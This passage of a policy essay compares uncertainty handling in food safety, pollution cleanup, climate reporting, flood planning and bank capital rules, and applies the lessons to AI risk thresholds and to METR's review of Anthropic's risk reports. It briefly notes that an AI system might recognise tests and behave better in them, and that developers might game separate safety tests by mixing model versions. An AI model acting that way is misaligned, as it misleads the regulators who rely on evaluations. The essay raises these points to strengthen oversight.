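The minimum safe margin was uncertain too. Standard practice called for a factor of 10 for differences between rats and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 because the rat study lasted only 90 days. Three toxicologists then each gave an extra factor that would make them at least 90% sure the result was protective. Their factors were 2.5, 5 and 10, and they later agreed on 10. With that factor, the minimum margin is 10 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2,000.

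Schrenk and colleagues kept the experts' answers separate rather than averaging them. They repeated the calculation for all nine pairs of answers, and again for each exposure estimate with the agreed factor. The margin ranged from 28 to 200 times the minimum. The exposure figure had at most a 5% chance of being too low and the toxicity factor at most a 10% chance, so each of the twelve results held with at least 85% probability.

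The panel nevertheless concluded with at least 99% certainty that the chemicals raised no health concern. The step from 85% to 99% was a judgement. The experts reasoned that the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to close a 28-fold gap, although one of them would have preferred to say "over 95%". Asking the experts more questions could have made this step part of the calculation. If they had been 99.5% sure that exposure was at most 4,500 picograms, and 99.5% sure that an extra factor of 50 was enough, the same method would have given 99% directly. Each of those figures is five times the worst answer, so together they would reduce the gap by a factor of 25, which is less than 28.

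The 99% doesn't cover damage to genes, for which the panel had so little evidence that it declined to give any probability. It recommended no further animal studies for assessing the risk to people, because exposure was so far below the level of concern.

Results are less clear when the bounds fall on both sides of the limit, as they did for the minimum margin of 25 in Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2024), *Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food*, which covers a group of flame retardants. The panel concluded that a health concern was "likely". EFSA's assessors therefore have a way to report an unclear result, but officials still have to decide how to respond to a concern that is likely but not certain.

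EFSA also discourages ranges that have no probability attached, because such a range "lacks a defined meaning" (*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*). An AI developer who reports a risk of "1 in a million to 1 in 1,000" should likewise say whether the range is meant to hold with 90% probability, 99% probability, or certainty.

### Upper estimates at US cleanup sites

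The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually estimates cancer risk by multiplying a person's average daily dose by a slope, which is the added lifetime risk per unit of dose. The slope is normally an upper confidence limit, so the true risk is probably lower than the estimate. For the country's most contaminated sites, a binding regulation sets the acceptable added lifetime risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The EPA generally bases its decisions on a "reasonable maximum" exposure, which is high but plausible.

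The choice made a large difference on the Hudson River, where General Electric plants had released PCBs, industrial chemicals linked to cancer. EPA's *Executive Summary Human Health Risk Assessment* assumes that an average angler eats the fish for 12 years and that cooking removes 20% of the PCBs. For the reasonable maximum, it assumes 40 years and no loss in cooking. These two changes alone would multiply the lifetime dose by about 4.2 if the fish stayed equally contaminated. For the reasonable maximum, EPA also assumed that the angler eats more fish, and it used a steeper slope from the range in *PCBs* (1996).

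The estimated cancer risk was about 3 in 100,000 for the average angler and about 1 in 1,000 for the reasonable maximum. The limit was 1 in 10,000, so only the estimate for the average angler met it. In 2002 EPA decided to have the river dredged because of the cancer risk, the PCBs' other threats to people's health, and their harm to wildlife.

Critics complain that cautious assumptions compound when multiplied. Suppose dose is the product of three independent factors with equally wide lognormal distributions, and an analyst sets each at its 95th percentile. Only about 1 person in 460 would receive more than the calculated dose, so the estimate describes someone far more exposed than the analyst probably intended.

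That criticism assumes the inputs are independent. If the same people eat the most fish, fish for the most years and use the dirtiest stretches of river, 5% of anglers could exceed the combined figure. With no assumption about how the inputs are related, probability bounds analysis shows only that at most 15% exceed it. An estimate built from three 95th percentiles may therefore be extremely cautious or not very cautious. For the Hudson, EPA also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which placed its reasonable maximum at about the 95th percentile. The agency had avoided much of the compounding by combining high inputs with average ones.

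EPA's later risk assessments for the Housatonic River in Massachusetts used probability bounds analysis alongside Monte Carlo simulation. The earlier estimates were so high that their precision hardly mattered. EPA had calculated that a nine-year-old who ate one meal of the river's fish a week for one summer would face non-cancer risks about 900 times the level it considers safe. Even if the combined effect of its assumptions had inflated that figure a hundredfold, the risk would still have been about nine times that level.

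Upper estimates do more damage when officials use them to set priorities. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made this objection in the 1980s. Suppose two sites each expose 100,000 people. The first is well studied, with a mean lifetime cancer risk of 5 in 100,000 and an upper estimate of 6 in 100,000. The second has a mean of 1 in 100,000 and an upper estimate of 20 in 100,000. Ranking by the upper estimate gives the second site priority, although cleaning up the first would prevent five expected cancers instead of one.

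An AI regulator could avoid this by using the upper estimate to decide whether a system passes and the mean to decide which risk to reduce first. If the regulator ranked risks by their upper estimates, the least understood ones would tend to come first. Some of those may deserve more research, but funding research is different from funding work to reduce the risk.

### The climate panel's two scales

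The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments and doesn't recommend policies. Its guidance for authors separates how probable a finding is from how good the evidence is. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" means 90–100% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Authors rate confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

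The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, unlike EFSA's. A finding with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", so "likely" gives only a lower bound on the probability. EFSA adapted its scale from the IPCC's but capped "likely" at 90%.

Several such statements together describe a credal set. In its 2021 report, the panel judged it likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5–4°C, and very likely that the warming would be 2–5°C. Taken literally, this allows a probability of up to 34% that warming falls outside the first range and up to 10% that it falls outside the second. In each case, all of that probability could lie above the range, so the upper probability of more than 4°C is 34%, and that of more than 5°C is 10%. The panel could narrow these figures with its best estimate and models, but a reader who has only the words can't.

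Most readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as the panel defines them. In experiments published in 2009 and 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they understood from sentences in IPCC reports. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, commonly well below 90% for "very likely" and well above 10% for "very unlikely". The 2014 experiment found this pattern across 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the words reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

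EFSA requires its assessors to give the numerical range alongside the verbal term, as in "likely (66–90% probability)". Anthropic's risk report calls one kind of misalignment "very unlikely" without giving a number. If readers interpret that phrase as they do in IPCC reports, many will take it to mean a probability above 10%, which may be much higher than Anthropic meant.

Readers can also misunderstand the second scale. "Low confidence" that storms have become stronger means that the evidence is poor, but a reader may take it to mean that they probably haven't. A risk report that uses both scales should therefore state, for example, "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the evidence for this range is weak".

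### Simulated futures on the Colorado River

Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, tests a proposed plan in a large number of simulated futures without first assigning probabilities to them. Analysts look for the conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method with RAND in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. One type of failure the study examined was the water in Lake Mead dropping below a set level. These failures were concentrated in futures where the river's long-term flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year dry spell averaged less than about 13 million. Water managers can watch for those conditions without agreeing on how probable they are. The study compared several sets of measures but didn't choose one.

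The method's most useful result is its description of what causes a plan to fail. The share of futures in which the plan fails is less informative, because it depends on which futures analysts choose to simulate. Suppose a plan fails in 60% of dry futures and 10% of wet ones. It fails in 35% of all futures if half are dry, but in 50% if four-fifths are dry. Treating either share as a probability would assign weights to the futures, which the method was designed to avoid.

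For an AI release, analysts could test different assumptions about the number and skill of attackers and the reliability of the safeguards. They might find that strict access fails only when more than 1,000 groups try to misuse the model and filters miss more than 5% of harmful requests. The developer could then monitor both numbers after release. The list of failure conditions doesn't include a rule for deciding whether to release the model, so someone would still need to supply one.

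### Thames Estuary 2100

London's flood planners deal with uncertainty by postponing decisions that don't have to be made yet. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from high tides. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the planners are keeping several options open. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four: improving the present barrier, combining it with areas that can store floodwater, building a new barrier, and building one with locks, which would let ships pass even if the gates had to close very often.

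Under the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review the state of the estuary every five years and update the plan every ten. They monitor sea level, the condition of the walls and banks, and the number of people and homes at risk. The deadlines can change in response to these observations without anyone first agreeing on a probability for each rate of sea-level rise.

The first full update of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan brought deadlines forward, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Defences upstream of the Thames Barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065, and the agency must choose the barrier's replacement by 2040 instead of 2050. The replacement must be working by 2070. The original plan favoured two options, but their costs and benefits are now so close to those of the others that the agency has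 kept them all.

The plan still depends on forecasts, because its 2070 date is based on current projections. The agency reviews those projections as well as its measurements because a new barrier takes so long to plan and build. Suppose the present defences can cope with another 40 cm of sea-level rise, and a replacement takes 30 years. At 8 mm a year, the defences would last 50 years, which leaves 20 years to decide. If the rate doubled to 16 mm a year, they would last 25 years, and the decision would already be five years late.

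The plan's dates may change again. In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its collection page on the plan. That month, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that London would need the new barrier 20 years sooner. If those 20 years are counted back from 2070, the barrier would have to be working by 2050, only ten years after the current deadline for choosing it.

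Capability thresholds for AI work similarly, since they tie a decision to something a developer can observe. They must also allow time to respond. If a developer needs six months to build new safeguards and models gain 20 points a year on some test, it must start building when models score at least 10 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles, it must start at least 20 points below. The Thames planners have an easier task because the sea rises gradually and tide gauges measure it directly, whereas an AI model can gain an ability from one version to the next and a test may miss it.

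### Info-gap studies

Researchers have applied info-gap theory to several problems that public agencies face. Helen Regan and colleagues (2005) used it to compare ways of protecting the Sumatran rhinoceros. Others used it to design surveillance for invasive species on Barrow Island, an Australian nature reserve with a large gas plant, and to study errors in flood models. Troffaes and Gosling also used it in their study of imported herds.

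These studies advise on particular decisions, and no regulator appears to have adopted info-gap robustness as a rule for approving products or projects. One likely reason is that regulators already use safety factors, which are simpler and can serve much the same purpose. EFSA's minimum margin, for example, requires the reference dose to be at least 2,000 times the exposure, and the panel built that number from separate factors for particular gaps in the evidence. A regulator who wanted a tenfold margin on an AI risk estimate could cite this practice as a precedent without relying on info-gap theory.

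### Expected shortfall in the Basel rules

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, used to base the capital for trading losses on value-at-risk, a percentile of possible losses. At the 99% level, this is the loss that a bank would exceed no more than 1% of the time, according to its model. In 2016 the committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall (also called conditional value-at-risk), which it calculates as the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The standard binds banks only where national law adopts it, and several large jurisdictions have postponed adoption.

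Suppose an investment has a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% value-at-risk is zero, because the loss is too improbable to count. The worst 2.5% of outcomes include the whole 0.9%, so the expected shortfall is

(0.9% × $100 million + 1.6% × $0) / 2.5% = $36 million.

If a bank holds two such investments with independent losses, the chance of at least one loss is about 1.8%. The 99% value-at-risk is zero for each investment but $100 million for the pair, so spreading the money appears to create risk. The pair's expected shortfall is $72 million, exactly the sum of the two individual expected shortfalls.

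Expected shortfall is a coherent risk measure, a term that Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. Such a measure meets four conditions:

- A portfolio that loses at least as much in every case has at least as high a risk.
- The risk of two portfolios together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling a portfolio doubles its risk.
- Adding a sum of cash reduces the risk by that sum.

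Artzner and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, every measure of this kind equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For expected shortfall at the Basel level, with *P* as the bank's own distribution, the set contains every distribution *Q* that makes no event more than 40 times as probable as *P* does:

expected shortfall = max E_Q[loss], where *Q*(A) ≤ 40 × *P*(A) for every event A.

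The 40 is 1 divided by 2.5%. In the example, the worst such distribution raises the probability of the loss from 0.9% to 36%, and 36% of $100 million is again $36 million.

This set resembles a credal set only in form, because it follows from the choice of 2.5% and not from the evidence. It has the same width whether the bank has fifty years of data or one. If the bank's model gives some loss a probability of zero, every distribution in the set does too, because 40 times zero is zero. An AI regulator who copied the formula would add caution about bad outcomes but would not correct for a risk model that leaves out a route to catastrophe.

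Another part of the Basel standard does account for thin evidence. A bank may use its own model for a market price only if it has enough records of real trades, such as 24 in a year with no long gaps. For other prices, it must calculate its loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as expected shortfall would require. A similar rule for AI might let developers use their own risk estimates for common cyberattacks, which leave many records, but require them to use a prescribed severe scenario for biological attacks.

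### What stress tests add

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a hypothetical disaster. For its 2024 test, the US Federal Reserve described a recession in which unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 36% and commercial property prices fell by 40%. It did not assign the recession a probability. The Federal Reserve uses the estimated losses to set part of each large bank's capital requirement.

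The main advantage of a stress test over expected shortfall is that its scenarios can include events that a bank's model treats as almost impossible. Each scenario also combines several shocks, such as a fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment, so nobody has to estimate how closely they are linked. In this respect, a stress test is like maximin applied to a short list of scenarios.

The list of test scenarios can be too short or out of date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest US mortgage companies, met a capital requirement based on a stress test shortly before the government had to rescue them in 2008. Their regulator had kept using a model built on old data while the mortgage market changed. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it tested every model against the same three attacks for ten years, especially if developers trained their models to pass those tests.

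*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* compares AI regulation to checking a financial position against a set of stress scenarios. It proves that such rules can be enforced through incentives alone only if the distributions of evidence that fail the rule form a credal set, which means that any random mixture of failures must also fail. A list of separate tests can violate this condition. Suppose a model must score more than 80% on each of two safety tests. One version scores 100% and 70%, and another scores 70% and 100%, so both fail. A developer who sends each request to one of the two versions at random averages 85% on both tests and passes, although every user still gets an answer from a version that failed. The regulator could prevent this by testing each version separately, but only if it knows which versions the developer is running.

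## Who supplies the probabilities and how they are checked

The companies that want to release AI models also supply most of the risk estimates used to judge those models. Each form of threshold gives the companies a reason to skew their estimates, though in different directions.

### What each clause rewards

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. If it applies to a single probability, a developer whose honest estimate is 2 in 10,000 has an incentive to report 0.9 in 10,000. If it applies to the upper end of an interval, a developer whose evidence leaves open anything from 0.1 to 10 in 10,000 has an incentive to report an interval that stops at 0.9. That interval is too narrow, but it makes the developer look well informed. If the limit applies to the lower end, a developer whose evidence supports 2 to 10 in 10,000 has an incentive to extend the interval down to 0.5. The wider interval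 looks modest, so it is harder to criticise.

A developer can also benefit from widening its probability interval under a clause based on E-admissibility. In the four-option release decision, an interval from 10% to 30% permits only strict access, but an interval from 4% to 30% also lets the regulator approve open release. The info-gap clause multiplies the developer's best estimate by ten, so halving the estimate also halves the figure that must meet the threshold.

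An analyst can understate a risk without lying outright. If the estimate is the product of five factors and the analyst lowers each by 20%, the product falls by two thirds, and a reviewer may find nothing to object to in any single factor.

### Scoring a forecast

Statisticians encourage honest forecasts by scoring them once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects to do worse with any other report. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

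*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the last term, so she does best by setting *q* equal to *p*. If she believes the probability is 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.28 for reporting 80%.

The quadratic rule barely penalizes a developer for misreporting the probability of a rare event. A developer that believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 and reports 1 in 100,000 adds only about 0.000001 to its expected penalty. Other rules penalize this more heavily, but a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late. Scoring is more useful for forecasts of a risk model's inputs, such as how many ways around a safeguard users will find next quarter.

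Honest reports are harder to reward when forecasts are intervals. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require an honest report to score at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. They prove that a scoring rule can meet this requirement only by giving every report the same score, so no rule can be strictly proper.

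Suppose a forecaster scored by the quadratic rule knows nothing about whether it will rain, so her honest interval is 0 to 100%. Her credal set includes a distribution under which rain is certain, and under that distribution a report of 100% receives no penalty. If no other report is to beat her honest one, the honest one must also receive no penalty when it rains, and by the same reasoning none when it stays dry. But then a forecaster who firmly believes 50%, and expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying so, can avoid that penalty by claiming to know nothing.

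Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by having the regulator explain how it will use the report. The forecaster receives a fee plus a share of the regulator's payoff from the decision. If the regulator announces a fixed rule such as Γ-maximin, the forecaster gains nothing by lying, but she may also gain nothing by reporting the whole interval. Only the top of the interval matters in the release decision, so she earns as much for reporting "30%" as for reporting "1% to 30%".

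They propose that the regulator draw the rule at random after receiving the report. For an interval, it could draw a weight between 0 and 1 and act as if the probability lay that fraction of the way from the bottom to the top. With an interval of 1% to 30%, a weight of 0.25 gives 8.25% and 0.75 gives 22.75%. Only the true interval gives the right figure for every weight.

The proof assumes that the forecaster uses the same weights to judge her own prospects. It also requires a decision that responds to small changes in probability, and the release decision does not, because open release is best at both 1% and 4%. A more serious problem is that a developer that stands to earn $50 million from a release is very unlikely to give that up for a forecaster's fee. The scheme suits independent experts better, though a regulator might struggle to defend choosing its decision rule by lottery.

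Calibration is a simpler check. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Twenty forecasts of 5% to 15% pass if one, two or three of the events happen. But a forecaster who always answers "0 to 100%" passes every time, so a regulator also has to look at how wide the intervals are.

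### Licences that unsafe providers would refuse

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh and another group of colleagues instead want licences that lead unsafe providers to stay out of the market voluntarily, without driving away safe ones.

In their model, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps the price the provider may charge, and the cap depends on the provider's test results. The regulator sees only a sample of results, while the provider knows the distribution they come from. The menu works if no non-compliant provider expects to recover its fee from any licence and every compliant provider expects a profit from at least one.

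In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the price cap is 250. If a licence let a provider charge the full price after passing a test and nothing after failing, a non-compliant provider could pass at most 15/250, or 6%, of the time before its expected revenue exceeded the fee. A compliant provider that passed 90% of the time would expect revenue of 225 before the fee.

The main theorem proves that such a menu exists if and only if the distributions of evidence that should fail form a closed, convex set. Convexity matters because expected income is an average. If a provider's expected income is at most 15 with either of two failing versions of a model, it is also at most 15 when the provider switches between them at random. So if the mixture counts as compliant, the menu can't reward it without also rewarding at least one of the failing versions.

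The earlier rule requiring more than 80% on each of two safety tests has this flaw. The regulator can fix it by treating every mixture of failures as a failure, which here means requiring an average above 90%. But the regulator would then refuse a version that scores 85% on both tests, even though it met the original rule.

The experiments are small, and none involves catastrophic risk. In a simulation, a provider whose distribution was an equal mixture of three forbidden distributions got a license when the regulator tested against each of the three separately, but not when it tested against every mixture of them. Another experiment used two systems that sort photographs of land birds and water birds. The system that relied on the background never recovered its fee, while the one trained to do well on the hardest group of photographs reached the price cap. A third experiment, on unequal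 treatment of two groups, used an imperfect measure that could exclude providers just within the limit.

The theorem does not support stating a frontier threshold over the credal set in a risk estimate. The theorem's credal set contains the kinds of evidence that should fail, whereas the one in a risk estimate contains the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. The theorem does give a reason to prefer one limit on total expected harm to separate limits on each kind of harm, because a mixture of systems that all exceed that single limit also exceeds it.

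Checking the probability of a rare harm still takes more observations than a developer can collect. One of the proposed licences works like a bet, in which the provider's stake grows with good results and shrinks with bad ones. If a safeguard has to work more than 90% of the time, the stake might grow by 10% with each success and shrink by 90% with each failure, so a provider whose safeguard works exactly 90% of the time would break even on average. If the safeguard works 99% of the time, the stake would typically grow from 15 to 250 in about 40 tests. If the requirement were 99.99%, each success could add only about 0.01%, and the same growth would take about 28,000 successes in a row. A developer can test a filter that many times, but when the requirement is a year without a catastrophe, each test takes a year.

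The model also assumes that providers care only about expected profit and that test results reflect behaviour in real use. A system that recognises tests and behaves better in them would get a licence that its real-world behaviour doesn't justify.

### Combining experts

A regulator can ask outside experts for estimates, but it then has to combine them. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 20 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 4.2 in 10,000, which is over the limit. Five experts who all said 4.2 would produce the same mean, so the mean doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The median is 0.3 in 10,000, which is under the limit, and it would stay the same however high the fifth estimate was. If the regulator keeps the full range, the fifth expert alone sets the upper bound and can block the release.

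Before dropping the highest and lowest answers, the regulator has to read the reasons behind them. An outlier may have misread the question, or she may be the only one who understands the attack, in which case dropping her answer would be reckless. The regulator should publish all five answers and let an outlier set the bound only if independent reviewers find her reasoning defensible.

Structured protocols are designed to improve experts' answers before they are combined. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, see the group's anonymous answers and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol adds a discussion between the two rounds so experts can clear up misread questions. SaferAI's experts followed the same sequence.

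Roger Cooke's "classical model" also tests the experts. They give ranges for questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight. If an expert gives twenty 90% intervals, about 18 should contain the true answer. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017 and found that most individual experts did poorly on accuracy, but the weighted combinations usually beat a plain average, even on questions held back from the weighting.

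It is unclear how far skill on such questions carries over to rare harms from AI. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated inputs for a Bayesian network from experts. Informed forecasters have also misjudged the pace of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evaluator METR then found that the speed of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This is a reason to test whether experts' ranges are too narrow, though one miss doesn't discredit a forecaster.

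### METR and Anthropic

METR made its finding in an assessment for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data from August to October 2026. The assessment included a review of Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration below a factor of two, the level at which its research threshold applies. METR also read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just under two, and Anthropic considered it more likely too high than too low but still called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

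METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

The two sides therefore nearly agreed on the number. They disagreed about how to report an estimate 1.5% below a limit when nobody could measure the pace that precisely. "Less than two" accurately describes the central estimate. The threshold would have counted as crossed under an upper-end clause, because both sides found a figure above two plausible, but not under a lower-end clause.

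METR's range depended on which uncertainties it included. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main benchmark analysis put progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Brinsa notes that the confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only error in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

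METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's later decision that it had met the threshold rested partly on its expectations for such models, so outsiders can't check that decision either.

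The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, because readers don't learn how many unfavourable ones a company has stopped.

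Reviewers can also accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. A regulator should ask reviewers to judge both the conclusion and the argument, because a weak method that gives the correct answer for one model is little help in assessing the next.

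### Checks a regulator could require

The regulator should choose and pay a second team, which records its own estimate before seeing the developer's. Unless both intervals lie on the same side of the limit, the developer should have to explain the difference, and the higher upper bound should apply in the meantime. A regulator that can't afford this for every release could audit releases chosen at random. If a developer gains $50 million by understating the risk and audits catch one case in five, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to remove the incentive.

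Developers should also publish the range they assume for each factor, how they think the factors are related, and which statistic they compare with the limit. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is, so readers learn little from the label. If some details would help attackers or competitors, the developer can give the full version to the regulator and state publicly which conclusions depend on the withheld details.

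The developer should justify each end of its interval separately, by explaining what evidence rules out a higher risk and what evidence rules out a lower one. This makes it harder to set either end too low. The regulator can also test the developer's judgement by asking it every quarter for 90% intervals for 40 quantities that will soon be known, such as benchmark scores and the number of successful attacks on its filters. About 36 of the results should fall inside their intervals. If only 25 do, the regulator has good reason to widen the developer's interval for the probability of catastrophe. The regulator should also compare the widths of the developer's intervals with those of outside forecasters, so that the developer can't pass by giving uselessly wide ones.

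Every estimate should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a serious incident, the failure of a safeguard or a test score outside the predicted range. Permission to release would lapse with the estimate, so the developer would have a reason to update it on time. A fixed date isn't enough when progress speeds up, because if the pace doubles, a six-month-old estimate is as outdated as a year-old one used to be. In a November filing that Zinner describes, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

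A revision should also follow when most of the company's staff gain access to a new model, a date METR used in its assessment. A revision at public release would come too late, because staff may already have used the model for months to help build its successor.
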